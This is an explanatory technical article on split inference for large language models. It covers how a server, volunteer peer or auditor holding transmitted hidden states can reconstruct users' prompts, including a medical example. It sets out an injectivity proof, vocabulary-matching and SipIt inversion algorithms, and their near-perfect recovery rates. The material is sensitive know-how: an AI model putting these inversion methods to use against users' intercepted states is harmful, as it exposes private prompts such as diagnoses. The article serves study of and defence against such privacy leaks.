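# Interception of hidden states in split language model inference

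## What the client sends and who can read it

Split inference runs a large language model across two or more computers. The user's device, called the client, runs the first few layers, and a server runs the rest. The text the user typed stays on the device. The client sends the server hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that the first layers compute from that text.

Engineers turned to split inference mainly because large models do not fit on phones and laptops. Many of them also offer it as a way to protect users' prompts, because the server receives hidden states instead of text. The prompt stays private only if nobody can reconstruct the words from those hidden states. Since 2025, several research groups have done so, recovering nearly every word in some tests.

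### From text to hidden states

Suppose somebody types this into a medical assistant:

> Anna Berg, 54, has HIV and takes 50 mg of dolutegravir daily. Can she take ibuprofen?

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A common word such as "has" is usually one token, while a rare word such as "dolutegravir", an HIV drug, is split into several. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens, and that of Meta's Llama 3 has more than 120,000. The prompt above is roughly 25 tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

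Each token number then selects one row of a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and it is the same for "HIV" wherever the word appears. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers, 32 in both of those models. Inside a layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. A layer's output vector for a token is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score per vocabulary entry, picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

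In most current models attention runs in one direction only. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe these "decoder-only" models as the dominant design: a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, express this as a formula, which in simplified notation is

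*h*(*t*, *m*) = *f*ₘ(*b*₁, …, *b*ₜ)

Here *h*(*t*, *m*) is the hidden state at position *t* after *m* layers, *b*₁ to *b*ₜ are the embeddings of the first *t* tokens, and *f*ₘ is the first *m* layers combined. The state at "Anna" therefore depends only on "Anna", the state at "HIV" depends on everything from "Anna" up to "HIV", and the state at "ibuprofen" depends on nearly the whole prompt, including the diagnosis.

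At least in the early layers, each hidden state depends far more on the token at its own position than on any other token. Luo and colleagues ran two sentences through the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama 3.2. The sentences differed only in their fourth word, which was "dog" in one and "cat" in the other. The hidden states differed strongly at the fourth position and far less at the positions after it. This makes the prompt easier to read from the hidden states, because each vector mostly reflects a single token.

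### One request, step by step

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the protocol formally. The model has *Q* layers, of which the client runs *Q*₁. The last layer the client runs is called the cut layer. *Q*₁ is much smaller than *Q*, and is 5 in most of the paper's experiments.

1. The client tokenizes the prompt and looks up the embeddings.
2. It runs layers 1 to *Q*₁, which gives one hidden state per token.
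3. It sends these vectors to the server in order.
4. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the vocabulary scores and picks the first token of the answer.
5. The same computation repeats for each further token until the answer ends.

Prefill is the first pass over the whole prompt, and decoding is the token-by-token processing that follows. During decoding, the client only has to send the newest token's vector, because the server keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache.

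In this plain version, the server produces the answer as readable text. If the reply to the question about Anna Berg discusses ibuprofen alongside HIV drugs, anyone who reads it can infer much of the prompt without any attack.

A second version keeps the last few layers on the client too. *RAC* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing the traffic, describes this local-cloud-local layout, in which the client runs the head and tail of the model, the cloud runs the middle, and the vocabulary scores never leave the device. The client sends vectors to the cloud and the cloud sends vectors back, once for the whole prompt and again for every token of the answer. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the layout U-shaped and also counts double traffic, though it covers training, where gradients have to travel as well.

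The U-shaped version protects the answer no better than the prompt. Each new answer token becomes an input for the next step, so the client runs it through the first layers and sends the resulting hidden state to the server, just as it does for the prompt. Anyone who can read the prompt from its hidden states can read the answer by the same method. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, points out that the vectors returned to the client are also exposed, because in the default setting of the paper's system they are only two layers short of the output.

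These messages are large. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, one token takes 8,192 bytes. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore takes about 819 KB, while its text would need a few hundred bytes. The example prompt, which has 85 characters, turns into roughly 205 KB. Compression can reduce this. Yang and colleagues send only the difference between each hidden state and a similar one that both sides already hold, using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. But the server has to rebuild a close copy of the original vector to compute with it, so compression alone gives no protection.

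Identifying one token out of about 120,000 takes about 17 bits, and the vector that represents it holds 65,536 bits. The vector is therefore more than large enough to identify the token, although size alone does not prove that the token is recoverable. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states.

### Where models run in this way

Most people who use language models today do not use split inference. Chen and colleagues reported in April 2026 that mainstream commercial models such as ChatGPT run in data centres, and Yang and colleagues said much the same about current services in August. Phone makers also put small models on the device. Google's Gemini Nano runs on some Android phones, and Apple runs what it can locally and passes heavier requests to its private cloud, which divides the work by request rather than by layer.

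The best-documented working system is Petals, a volunteer network in the style of BitTorrent. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, built it so that people without expensive hardware could run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by passing hidden states along a chain of other people's graphics cards. The client holds only the embeddings and the output layer, under 3% of BLOOM's weights according to Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*. Their test across 14 servers in Europe and North America produced a little under one token per second. Development has since slowed or stopped: a June 2026 record at ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, dates the last change to the code to September 2024. (That is evidence about the code. The network itself may still be running.)

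*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names the open-source project LocalAI and the start-up Nesa as builders of similar platforms. *Parallax* (2025) describes a system tested on volunteer machines, and *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents another, BloomBee, for consumer hardware on the public internet. Other research covers phones and edge devices. *Splitwise* (2025) proposes moving the cut as network conditions change, and *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026) considers splitting for small devices on future 6G networks, where a later cut layer requires more energy and memory from the device.

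Speed is the main obstacle. *WISP* (2026) argues that the traffic in hidden states often cancels the gain from sharing the computation. Cunningham's measurements support this for a link between a home graphics card and a rented cloud machine. Each token of Mistral 7B took about 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network round trip. This gave around 8 tokens per second, compared with about 39 when the home card ran the entire model alone. Splitting is worthwhile only when the model is too big for the client. *FlexSpec* (2026) avoids the traffic by sending token numbers instead of hidden states, which is fast but conceals nothing, since token numbers can be converted directly back to text.

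Split inference for language models therefore looks, so far, like a matter for researchers and volunteer projects more than a common commercial product.

### Who can obtain the hidden states

An eavesdropper on the network is the easiest interceptor to stop. Ordinary transport encryption, the kind that protects web pages, makes the vectors unreadable in transit, and Cunningham's system sends its traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Message sizes stay visible, however, and each token adds a fixed number of bytes, so an eavesdropper may still learn roughly how long the prompt is.

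This kind of encryption protects the vectors only until they reach the server, which needs the unencrypted vectors for its computation. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the server as the adversary. They assume it is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol and returns correct answers, so the user would notice nothing, but also tries to reconstruct the prompt from the data it legitimately receives.

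In a volunteer network, anyone who contributes a graphics card can take the same position. Qu and colleagues study a peer that hosts some of the middle layers, passes on correct results and keeps a copy of the incoming vectors. Petals makes this easy because the client picks its chain of servers for speed, from machines run by strangers. The first peer in the chain is especially well placed to read the input. If the client runs no transformer layers, that peer receives the embeddings and can read them just by comparing each vector with the rows of a public table. Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that peers serving the first layers can recover the input, and they advised people with sensitive data to use trusted servers or set up a private network. They left cryptography and protective hardware, such as trusted execution environments, to future work.

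An auditor may also hold hidden states, whether or not the model is split. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, point out that hidden states can reveal factual errors, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and planted backdoors, so a company might give the states to an outside firm for safety checks. The firm could store them and try to invert them later.

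### What an interceptor may know besides

An attacker who intercepts the vectors also needs some way to connect them with text. The most direct way is to have a copy of the client layers' weights. An attacker with this copy (a white-box attacker) can run those layers on any guessed text and compare the result with the intercepted vector.

The papers disagree about which models people will split. Fan and colleagues think splitting suits owners of proprietary models, who can keep most of the weights on their own server. Qu and colleagues think proprietary models are unsuitable, because participants must hold part of the weights, and they expect open models to dominate. The difference matters little to the user, because the server's owner has all the weights if the model is proprietary, and anyone can download them if it is open.

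Cunningham explicitly assumes the opposite, that the server does not have the client's weights. If the model is public, this assumption holds only if the user's organisation has changed the client layers, for example by fine-tuning them, and keeps the changed layers secret. Qu and colleagues examine a case of this kind, which they call grey-box, where the attacker knows the public base model and lacks only the client's LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added in fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues observe that most models are derived from a few public ones, so even an attacker with no weights can start by testing whether the target is related to a known model.

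An attacker without any weights (the black-box case) can still train a decoder if they can submit their own text and see the resulting hidden states, which gives them pairs of known tokens and vectors. Peers in a volunteer network can do this easily, since they may run a client as well as a server. They are limited by how many tokens they can submit and whether their own text resembles the victim's. Luo and colleagues build three attackers around those limits. They also call the setting black-box, though all three attackers have the weights of the client module they run, but not those of the layers that other peers host.

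| Study | Interceptor | Client weights | Queries and similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Server | All | Not needed |
| Qu and colleagues | Peer hosting later layers | All, or all but the client's adapter | Not needed |
| Dong and colleagues | Server or peer | All | Not needed |
| Dong and colleagues | Auditor | None | Can query; has text of a roughly similar kind |
| Luo and colleagues | Peer who also runs a client | Those of its own client module, but not of layers that other peers host | Unlimited queries with matching text; unlimited queries with other text; or few queries and no text |
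| Cunningham | Server | None | About 880 training pairs of vectors and tokens |

The same score is more alarming from an attacker low in this table than from one near the top, because the lower attacker had less to work with. But a user of an open model should expect the attackers near the top.

### Earlier attacks on images and embeddings

Attacks of this type began before language models were split, with image classifiers divided between a device and the cloud. *PATROL* (2023), a proposed defence for such systems, credits two groups, led by He and by Oh, with reconstructing input pictures from the features that the device sent, and lists later attacks that used trained generative networks. According to Cunningham, He's group also found that the reconstructions got much worse as the device ran more layers. Qu and colleagues explain that text was harder to reconstruct because an attacker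 can change a pixel slightly but can change a word only by replacing it. Researchers next attacked text embeddings, the vectors that a small language model such as BERT produces to represent a word or sentence. Some searched for an input that would reproduce the embedding, and others trained a decoder to write the text out. Dong and colleagues report that this work covered models of up to 110 million parameters and texts of up to 422 tokens. The same methods did badly on hidden states from deep inside much larger models, and many people had come to believe that those states were impossible to invert.

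### How to count what an attack recovers

The simplest measure is the token recovery rate, the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack gets right. Fan and colleagues split this into precision, the share of the reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall, the share of the original tokens that the reconstruction contains. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low value of either lowers the score.

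Papers differ on whether token order counts. The token-matching criterion of Dong and colleagues compares the two collections of tokens and ignores their positions. ROUGE-L accounts for order by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and measuring its length against the lengths of the texts. Exact match, the strictest measure, counts a prompt only if all of it was recovered without error, and the score for a test set is the share of prompts that qualify.

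None of these measures accounts for what a token means. The table gives their values for three hypothetical reconstructions of the prompt about Anna Berg, assuming that the prompt has 25 tokens and that each name, number and diagnosis is a single token.

| Reconstruction | Token recovery rate | F1, order ignored | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HIV" comes out as "flu", the rest is right | 96% | 0.96 | 0.96 | No |
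| Age and dose change places | 92% | 1.00 | 0.92 | No |
| Only "Anna", "Berg" and "HIV" are right | 12% | 0.12 | 0.12 | No |

The first attack scores 96% but gets the diagnosis wrong, although a careful reader could work out the correct one from the name of the drug. The second gets a perfect F1 even though it swaps the patient's age and dose, giving an age of 50 and a dose of 54 mg. The third looks like a failure by its score but does the most obvious harm, because it reveals a name next to a diagnosis, which is what the user most wanted to hide.

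Real reconstructions contain similar errors. Fan and colleagues show one obtained after the client had set 70% of the transmitted values to zero as a defence. It reproduces most of a question about why some people enjoy being frightened, but gives the last word as "vascular" instead of "experiences". A reader can tell from the context that "vascular" is wrong, but could not use the surrounding words to correct a wrong surname or dose.

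Long prompts make the problem worse. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.88 out of 100. If precision and recall are about equal, about 540 tokens were wrong. Those tokens could be commas and articles or drug names, and the score would be the same. A tester has to count the recovered names, numbers and diagnoses separately to find out how much of a patient's private information is exposed.

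## Why hidden states determine the prompt

An interceptor can recover a whole prompt only if the hidden states still contain it. They might not, because many operations inside a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, gives practically the same output for a vector and for its double. SiLU, a function that many models apply in their feed-forward steps, dips slightly before it rises, so two different inputs can give the same output. Attention blends the vectors of many tokens into one. After several layers, two different prompts might well end up with identical hidden states, and nobody could tell which one the user had typed.

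*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in ordinary decoder-only models, the function that turns a prompt into hidden states is almost always injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same hidden states.

The theorem is about hidden states, which can differ between prompts even when the answers are the same. Many different prompts get the same answer, for instance when they all end with "answer with yes or no". A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, recalls thousands of users on X posting ChatGPT screenshots to "disprove" the result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's next-token probabilities, which would also differ from prompt to prompt. On that account,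 the prompt stops being identifiable only when the model picks a single token and discards the other probabilities.

### How much one vector can hold

One hidden state has 65,536 bits, and identifying a token takes about 17, so a single vector has room to encode every token in a prompt of roughly 3,850 tokens. The 25-token prompt about Anna Berg needs about 425 bits, less than 1% of one vector, and the client sends 25 vectors.

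By the same count, beyond about 3,850 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors of 16-bit numbers, so some long prompts must share a final vector and cannot be told apart from it alone. This does not protect the user in split inference, because each token has its own vector.

Capacity alone is not proof, but a much smaller function shows why collisions are rare. Suppose the vocabulary consists of the numbers 1, 2 and 5, and the "model" is

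*f*(*x*) = (*x* − *θ*)²

with a single weight, *θ*. If *x* could be any number, *f* would not be injective, since squaring removes the sign. But *x* can only be 1, 2 or 5. The tokens 1 and 2 collide only if *θ* is exactly 1.5, 1 and 5 only if it is 3, and 2 and 5 only if it is 3.5. Anyone who picks *θ* at random from a continuous range will miss those three values with probability one. The proof for transformers follows the same reasoning, with billions of weights instead of one.

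### The theorem and its proof

In symbols, the theorem is

*s* ≠ *s*′ ⇒ *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s*′; *θ*)

where *s* and *s*′ are any two prompts within the model's maximum length, *θ* stands for all the trained weights, and *r* is the last-layer hidden state of the prompt's final token. It holds with probability one, provided that the weights started out as a random draw from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training took a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

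The proof begins with the kind of function a transformer is. A function is real-analytic if, around every point, a power series (in effect an endless polynomial) reproduces it exactly. Sums, products and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is division by something that cannot be zero. Attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions are combinations of these, so the hidden state is a real-analytic function of the weights. For two given prompts, let

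*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖²

be the squared distance between their final states. It is zero exactly where the prompts collide. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout any region, however small, is zero everywhere. So either the two prompts collide for every possible choice of weights, or the weights at which they collide form a set of measure zero, which takes up no more of the space of weights than a line takes up of a sheet of paper. A random draw lands on such a set with probability zero.

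One choice of weights that gives two prompts different final states is enough to rule out that they collide for every choice of weights. For example, the prompt about Anna Berg and a copy with "flu" in place of "HIV" both end in the same question mark. One attention head in the first layer can be set so that the question mark attends almost entirely to the position of the diagnosis, where "HIV" contributes a fixed vector and "flu" contributes none. If every later layer passes its input on unchanged, the two final states differ. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, switching off all the layers leaves only the token and position embeddings, which can be chosen to differ between the two prompts. Such weights would make a useless language model, but the proof only needs them to exist. Since the number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite, the collision sets of all pairs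 together still have measure zero.

Trained weights are not a random draw, but they still miss the collision set with probability one if each gradient descent step has a step size below 1, whichever examples go into each training batch. One step replaces *θ* with *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *η* is the step size and *L* the training loss. To move the weights into the collision set with positive probability, a step would have to flatten a whole region of the space of weights onto a set without volume. The determinant of the step's Jacobian matrix measures how the step changes volumes, so it would have to be zero throughout that region. This determinant is real-analytic, so one non-zero value shows that it is zero almost nowhere. Nikolaou and colleagues compute it at the point where all weights are zero. From the eigenvalues they give, it equals (1 − *η*²‖*w*‖²)ᵈ, where *d* is the width of the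 hidden state and *w* is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of *w* is below 1, so the determinant at this point is positive for every step size below 1.

### From the last vector to the vectors the client sends

The theorem covers the last layer, but its conclusion also holds for the early-layer states that a client sends in split inference. The server computes the final state from the vectors it receives, so if two prompts produced the same vectors at the cut layer, they would also produce the same final state, which the theorem rules out. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also proves a version for each layer separately.

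Split inference exposes much more than the theorem requires, because the client sends a vector for every position. In principle, the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work. An interceptor who has every vector can work from left to right. At each position, they already know the earlier tokens and only have to find which of about 128,000 candidates comes next. The paper's recovery algorithm, SipIt, relies on this.

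### Where the guarantee stops

The activation function has to be real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 models and model families they checked, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, meet this condition. ReLU, which is common in older networks, does not, because it has a corner at zero. Von Strauss extends the training part of the proof to Adam, the optimiser used to train most large models, but only for calculations with exact real numbers. The proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice. The guarantee does not apply to a model that fails to meet one of these conditions, though its prompts do not necessarily collide.

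The proof uses a model that adds a position vector to each token embedding, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, which leaves a small exception. If a prompt only repeats one token and lacks the special start token that these models normally put first, attention averages identical vectors, so the last hidden state is the same however often the token occurs. An interceptor in split inference could still learn the number of repetitions by counting the hidden states.

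A client can also create collisions by hand by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the hidden states. For example, it could hide a diagnosis by giving "HIV" and "flu" the same embedding, but the server couldn't tell them apart either and would give the same advice for both.

### Searching for collisions

Real models run on rounded numbers and their training includes steps that the proof leaves out, so it is worth testing them directly. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found no collision in any model or at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts. The paper's threshold for a collision is 0.000001.

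| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 14B, 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The smallest distances are in the first layer, close to where a client would usually cut the model, and even there they are at least a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth, as Von Strauss also found in Llama 3 and Qwen models, but the vectors get longer in deeper layers too. After correcting for vector length, the distances stay roughly constant.

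A random sample contains few prompts that are nearly alike, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions where they seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B this made more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. (The paper gives the same number for GPT-2 Small, although ten prompts and a vocabulary of 50,257 should yield only about 12.6 billion pairs if the comparisons stay within each prompt.) This test resembles the search by an interceptor who has worked out the beginning of a prompt and is trying every possible next token.

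Another of their tests shows that prompts with the same next word can have different states. They put 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia before the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next word was always "dog" and the prompts differed only in text well before the final token. The states at the final token were still all different. The smallest distance between them in the first layer was 0.012 for Mistral 7B and 0.046 for Llama 3.1 8B, and in the last layer it was 3.494 and 6.227, respectively.

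For both Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs in the main sample were mostly snippets of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end. If any prompts are hard to tell apart, they seem to be ones whose differences hardly matter.

These tests cannot prove that no collision exists. The number of possible 25-token prompts has 128 digits, and the blog post reasonably calls the collision threshold somewhat arbitrary. But the tests make it very unlikely that collisions are common enough to protect an ordinary user.

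Rounding is a more realistic way to lose information, and it can affect either the weights or the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and to 4 bits and found no collisions. They write that this more than doubled the smallest distances, which is true for all three models at 8 bits but only for Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the smallest distance grew by a factor of about 1.8 for Llama and about 1.5 for Mistral.

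The effect of rounding matters more for split inference, because the client might round the hidden states to save bandwidth. Von Strauss tested this on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Those collisions involve only the last token's state, so a server that receives the states of all positions has more information for telling prompts apart.

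### What an interceptor still needs

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt is correct, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Trying all 25-token prompts one by one is infeasible. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a study of GPT-2, treats the existence of a single answer as settled and computing it as the difficult part. With standard settings, the study's search recovered only 66.9% of ten-token prompts without error.

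The theorem also concerns only exact values. Two different states can be so close that a little rounding or noise makes them indistinguishable. In the small example with the tokens 1, 2 and 5, setting *θ* to 1.5001 gives about 0.2501 for token 1 and 0.2499 for token 2, and both round to 0.25 at two decimals. How much noise it takes to make a real hidden state ambiguous depends on the distances between candidates, which the theorem does not give.

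An altered hidden state may not match any prompt exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by modifying its hidden states, almost surely produces states that no real prompt could produce. An interceptor who receives altered states therefore has to look for the prompt whose hidden states are closest to them.

Finally, an interceptor can use the theorem only if they know the function. In the small example, an output of 4 means token 2 if *θ* is 0 and token 5 if *θ* is 7. An encrypted message likewise determines its text only for someone who has the key. In split inference, the weights of the client layers serve as the key. The server's operator can usually obtain them, so injectivity is a much more serious problem here than in encryption.

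### Hidden states and data protection

Nikolaou and colleagues argue from their result that any system that stores, caches or transmits hidden states, which they call "the prompt in disguise", is in effect handling the user's exact words. They say it should therefore have the same data-protection duties as a system that handles the text itself.

They contrast this with a 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg data protection commissioner, which held that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. The Hamburg paper came out before the theorem and deals with training data stored in weights, not hidden states computed from a user's prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski similarly conclude from their experiments that GPT-2's last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text.

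The argument is convincing for a server operator who holds both the vectors and the weights, because that operator can use the weights to recover the prompt from the vectors. It is weaker for a company that stores the vectors but has no access to the model. The theorem alone does little to settle that case, which depends on how well people can reconstruct text from the vectors without the weights.

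## Recovering the prompt one token at a time

An interceptor who holds the weights of the client layers can recover a prompt by guessing each token in turn, a method called vocabulary matching. They run candidate tokens through those layers until the result for one matches the first intercepted hidden state. They then fix that token and search for the next in the same way, until they reach the end of the prompt. *OSNIP* (2026), a proposed defence, includes a "Vocabulary-Matching Attack" among its tests.

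### A three-word example

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only the words "no", "fever" and "pain", with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The client runs a single layer, which adds half the average of all earlier embeddings to each token's embedding. A user types "fever no pain", and the client sends the vectors (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (2.25, 2.25). The interceptor computes the vector each word would have produced at each position.

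| Position | Intercepted vector | Already recovered | If "no" | If "fever" | If "pain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | Nothing | (1, 0) | **(0, 1)** | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | fever | **(1, 0.5)** | (0, 1.5) | (2, 2.5) |
| 3 | (2.25, 2.25) | fever no | (1.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 1.25) | **(2.25, 2.25)** |

Nine tests are enough to recover the prompt, although there are 27 possible three-word prompts. In general, a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᴺ prompts of length *N*, but the search needs at most *V* × *N* tests. For the 25-token prompt about Anna Berg and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is at most about 3.2 million tests, while the number of possible prompts has 128 digits.

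The interceptor needs fewer guesses because attention is one-way (causal), so it can identify the first token before knowing anything about the second. If the layer also mixed in later tokens, the first vector would depend on the whole prompt, and the interceptor would have to guess all three tokens together.

### Matching in a real model

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested this search on two open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. In *Hidden No More*, the version they published at a machine learning conference that July, they call the attack conceptually simple but say that, to their knowledge, nobody had described it before or shown that it works in practice.

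In the three-word example, the right candidate reproduces the intercepted vector exactly. On real hardware it usually doesn't. A graphics card adds up thousands of rounded numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can change from run to run, and with rounded numbers the order affects the sum. Different chips and software settings cause further small differences. The attack therefore measures the L1 distance between the candidate's vector *g* and the intercepted vector *h*, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and accepts the candidate if

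|*g*₁ − *h*₁| + |*g*₂ − *h*₂| + … + |*g*_d − *h*_d| < *ε*

where *d* is the width of the hidden state and *ε* is a threshold. If no token in the vocabulary gets below the threshold, the attack takes the one with the smallest distance.

Thomas and colleagues tuned *ε* separately for each layer on 50 sample prompts, which any attacker with the model could also do. For Llama, the best value was 0.6 after layer 1 and 156 after layer 26. Averaged over 4,096 entries, these thresholds allow a difference of about 0.00015 per entry after layer 1 and 0.04 after layer 26. They suggest that the threshold rises with depth because small numerical differences grow as they pass through the layers.

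Going through the vocabulary in arbitrary order would take *V*/2 tests per position on average, or 128,000 for Gemma, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. The attack instead feeds the tokens recovered so far into a language model and tests candidates in order of their predicted probability, which reduces the average to about 100. In the experiments, the model under attack also supplied these predictions, but any model with the same tokenizer could do so. After "50 mg of", for instance, the first token of a drug name should come up fairly early. A surname such as "Berg" will usually take longer, but the attack will still reach it because the list includes every token in the vocabulary.

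A second shortcut is to compute the attention keys and values for the recovered tokens once and reuse them for every candidate at the next position, since those candidates all follow the same tokens. Across ten prompts, this made the attack 15 to 30 times faster. With both shortcuts, a 50-token prompt takes around two minutes instead of many hours. At that rate, one machine could recover about 720 such prompts a day, enough to spy on one person but slow for reading everything a busy service receives.

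The main test used 1,000 prompts from a collection of educational web pages, cut to at most 50 tokens. The pages were newer than both models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised them and made unrealistically good predictions as a result. The table gives the share of prompts that the attack recovered without error.

| Layer | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11 and 16 | 100% | 100% |
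| 21 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 26 | 100% | 99.7% |

Gemma has only 26 layers, so even its last layer gave no protection. A later cut layer therefore gives the client almost no extra protection against this attack.

The few failures came from the shortcut, mostly on prompts with unexpected line breaks or hyphens. There, the language model sometimes ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's distance was below the threshold, so the attack accepted it without testing the right one. The right token usually had an even smaller distance. Accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high" occasionally caused the same problem, while natural ones such as "he had had an operation" did not. Testing the whole vocabulary and choosing the closest token would avoid these errors but take far longer.

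Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, apply the same token-by-token search to a server's key-value cache, but calculate the threshold separately for each batch of candidates. They accept a candidate if its distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. Their attacker is the company that runs the service. They point out that servers often store or move these caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow down the answers. If a server in split inference does the same, someone other than its operator may also be able to recover the prompt.

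### SipIt

SipIt, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, also works from left to right and tests one token at a time. It chooses its candidates differently. Instead of predicting the next token from the text so far, it uses the intercepted vector to work out what the missing embedding should look like. For each position it goes through these steps:

1. Put a trial vector *e* where the unknown token's embedding belongs, and run it through the layers after the tokens already recovered. The trial vector doesn't have to be the embedding of any real token.
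2. Compute the loss ½‖*F*(*e*) − *h*‖², where *F*(*e*) is the resulting hidden state and *h* is the intercepted one.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and move *e* a small step the opposite way.
4. Test the untried token whose embedding is closest to *e*. If its hidden state matches *h*, accept it. Otherwise cross it off and go back to step 1.

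After every 50 candidates, the algorithm moves *e* onto the nearest embedding of a token it has not yet tried, to keep the search close to real tokens.

SipIt never tests a token twice at the same position, so it needs at most *T* × *V* tests for a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens. By the injectivity theorem, only the right token matches, with probability one. The paper also proves that SipIt tolerates some noise. Let *Δ* be the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidates at a position. If the noise is no larger than the tolerance *ε*, and *ε* is below *Δ*/2, the search accepts only the right token. If a wrong token's state were also within *ε* of the intercepted vector, it would be within 2*ε* of the right token's state, which is impossible because 2*ε* is less than *Δ*.

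In the three-word example, the closest candidates are "no" and "fever", whose vectors are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so an attacker can still identify the right word if the noise is shorter than about 0.7. For a real model, the attacker doesn't know *Δ* in advance. They can start with a small tolerance and raise it only if nothing matches, or set it using hidden states from text they already know.

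The proof holds for any order that eventually covers the whole vocabulary, even a random one, so it does not depend on the gradient. It should therefore also cover the search by Thomas and colleagues if their threshold is low enough. Their published algorithm stops at the first candidate below the threshold and scans the whole vocabulary only if it finds none, although Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as having to score every token before deciding. The two attacks are thus more alike than that description suggests, though SipIt comes with a proof and orders candidates differently. The errors in the earlier attack arose where its threshold was too loose for the proof to apply.

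SipIt recovered every token in all the reported tests. In the first, which used 100 prompts of 20 tokens each on GPT-2 Small, it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, though some prompts took much longer (the standard deviation was 36 seconds). Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes per prompt. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to find prompts with a desired effect, ran for 102 minutes on average and recovered nothing.

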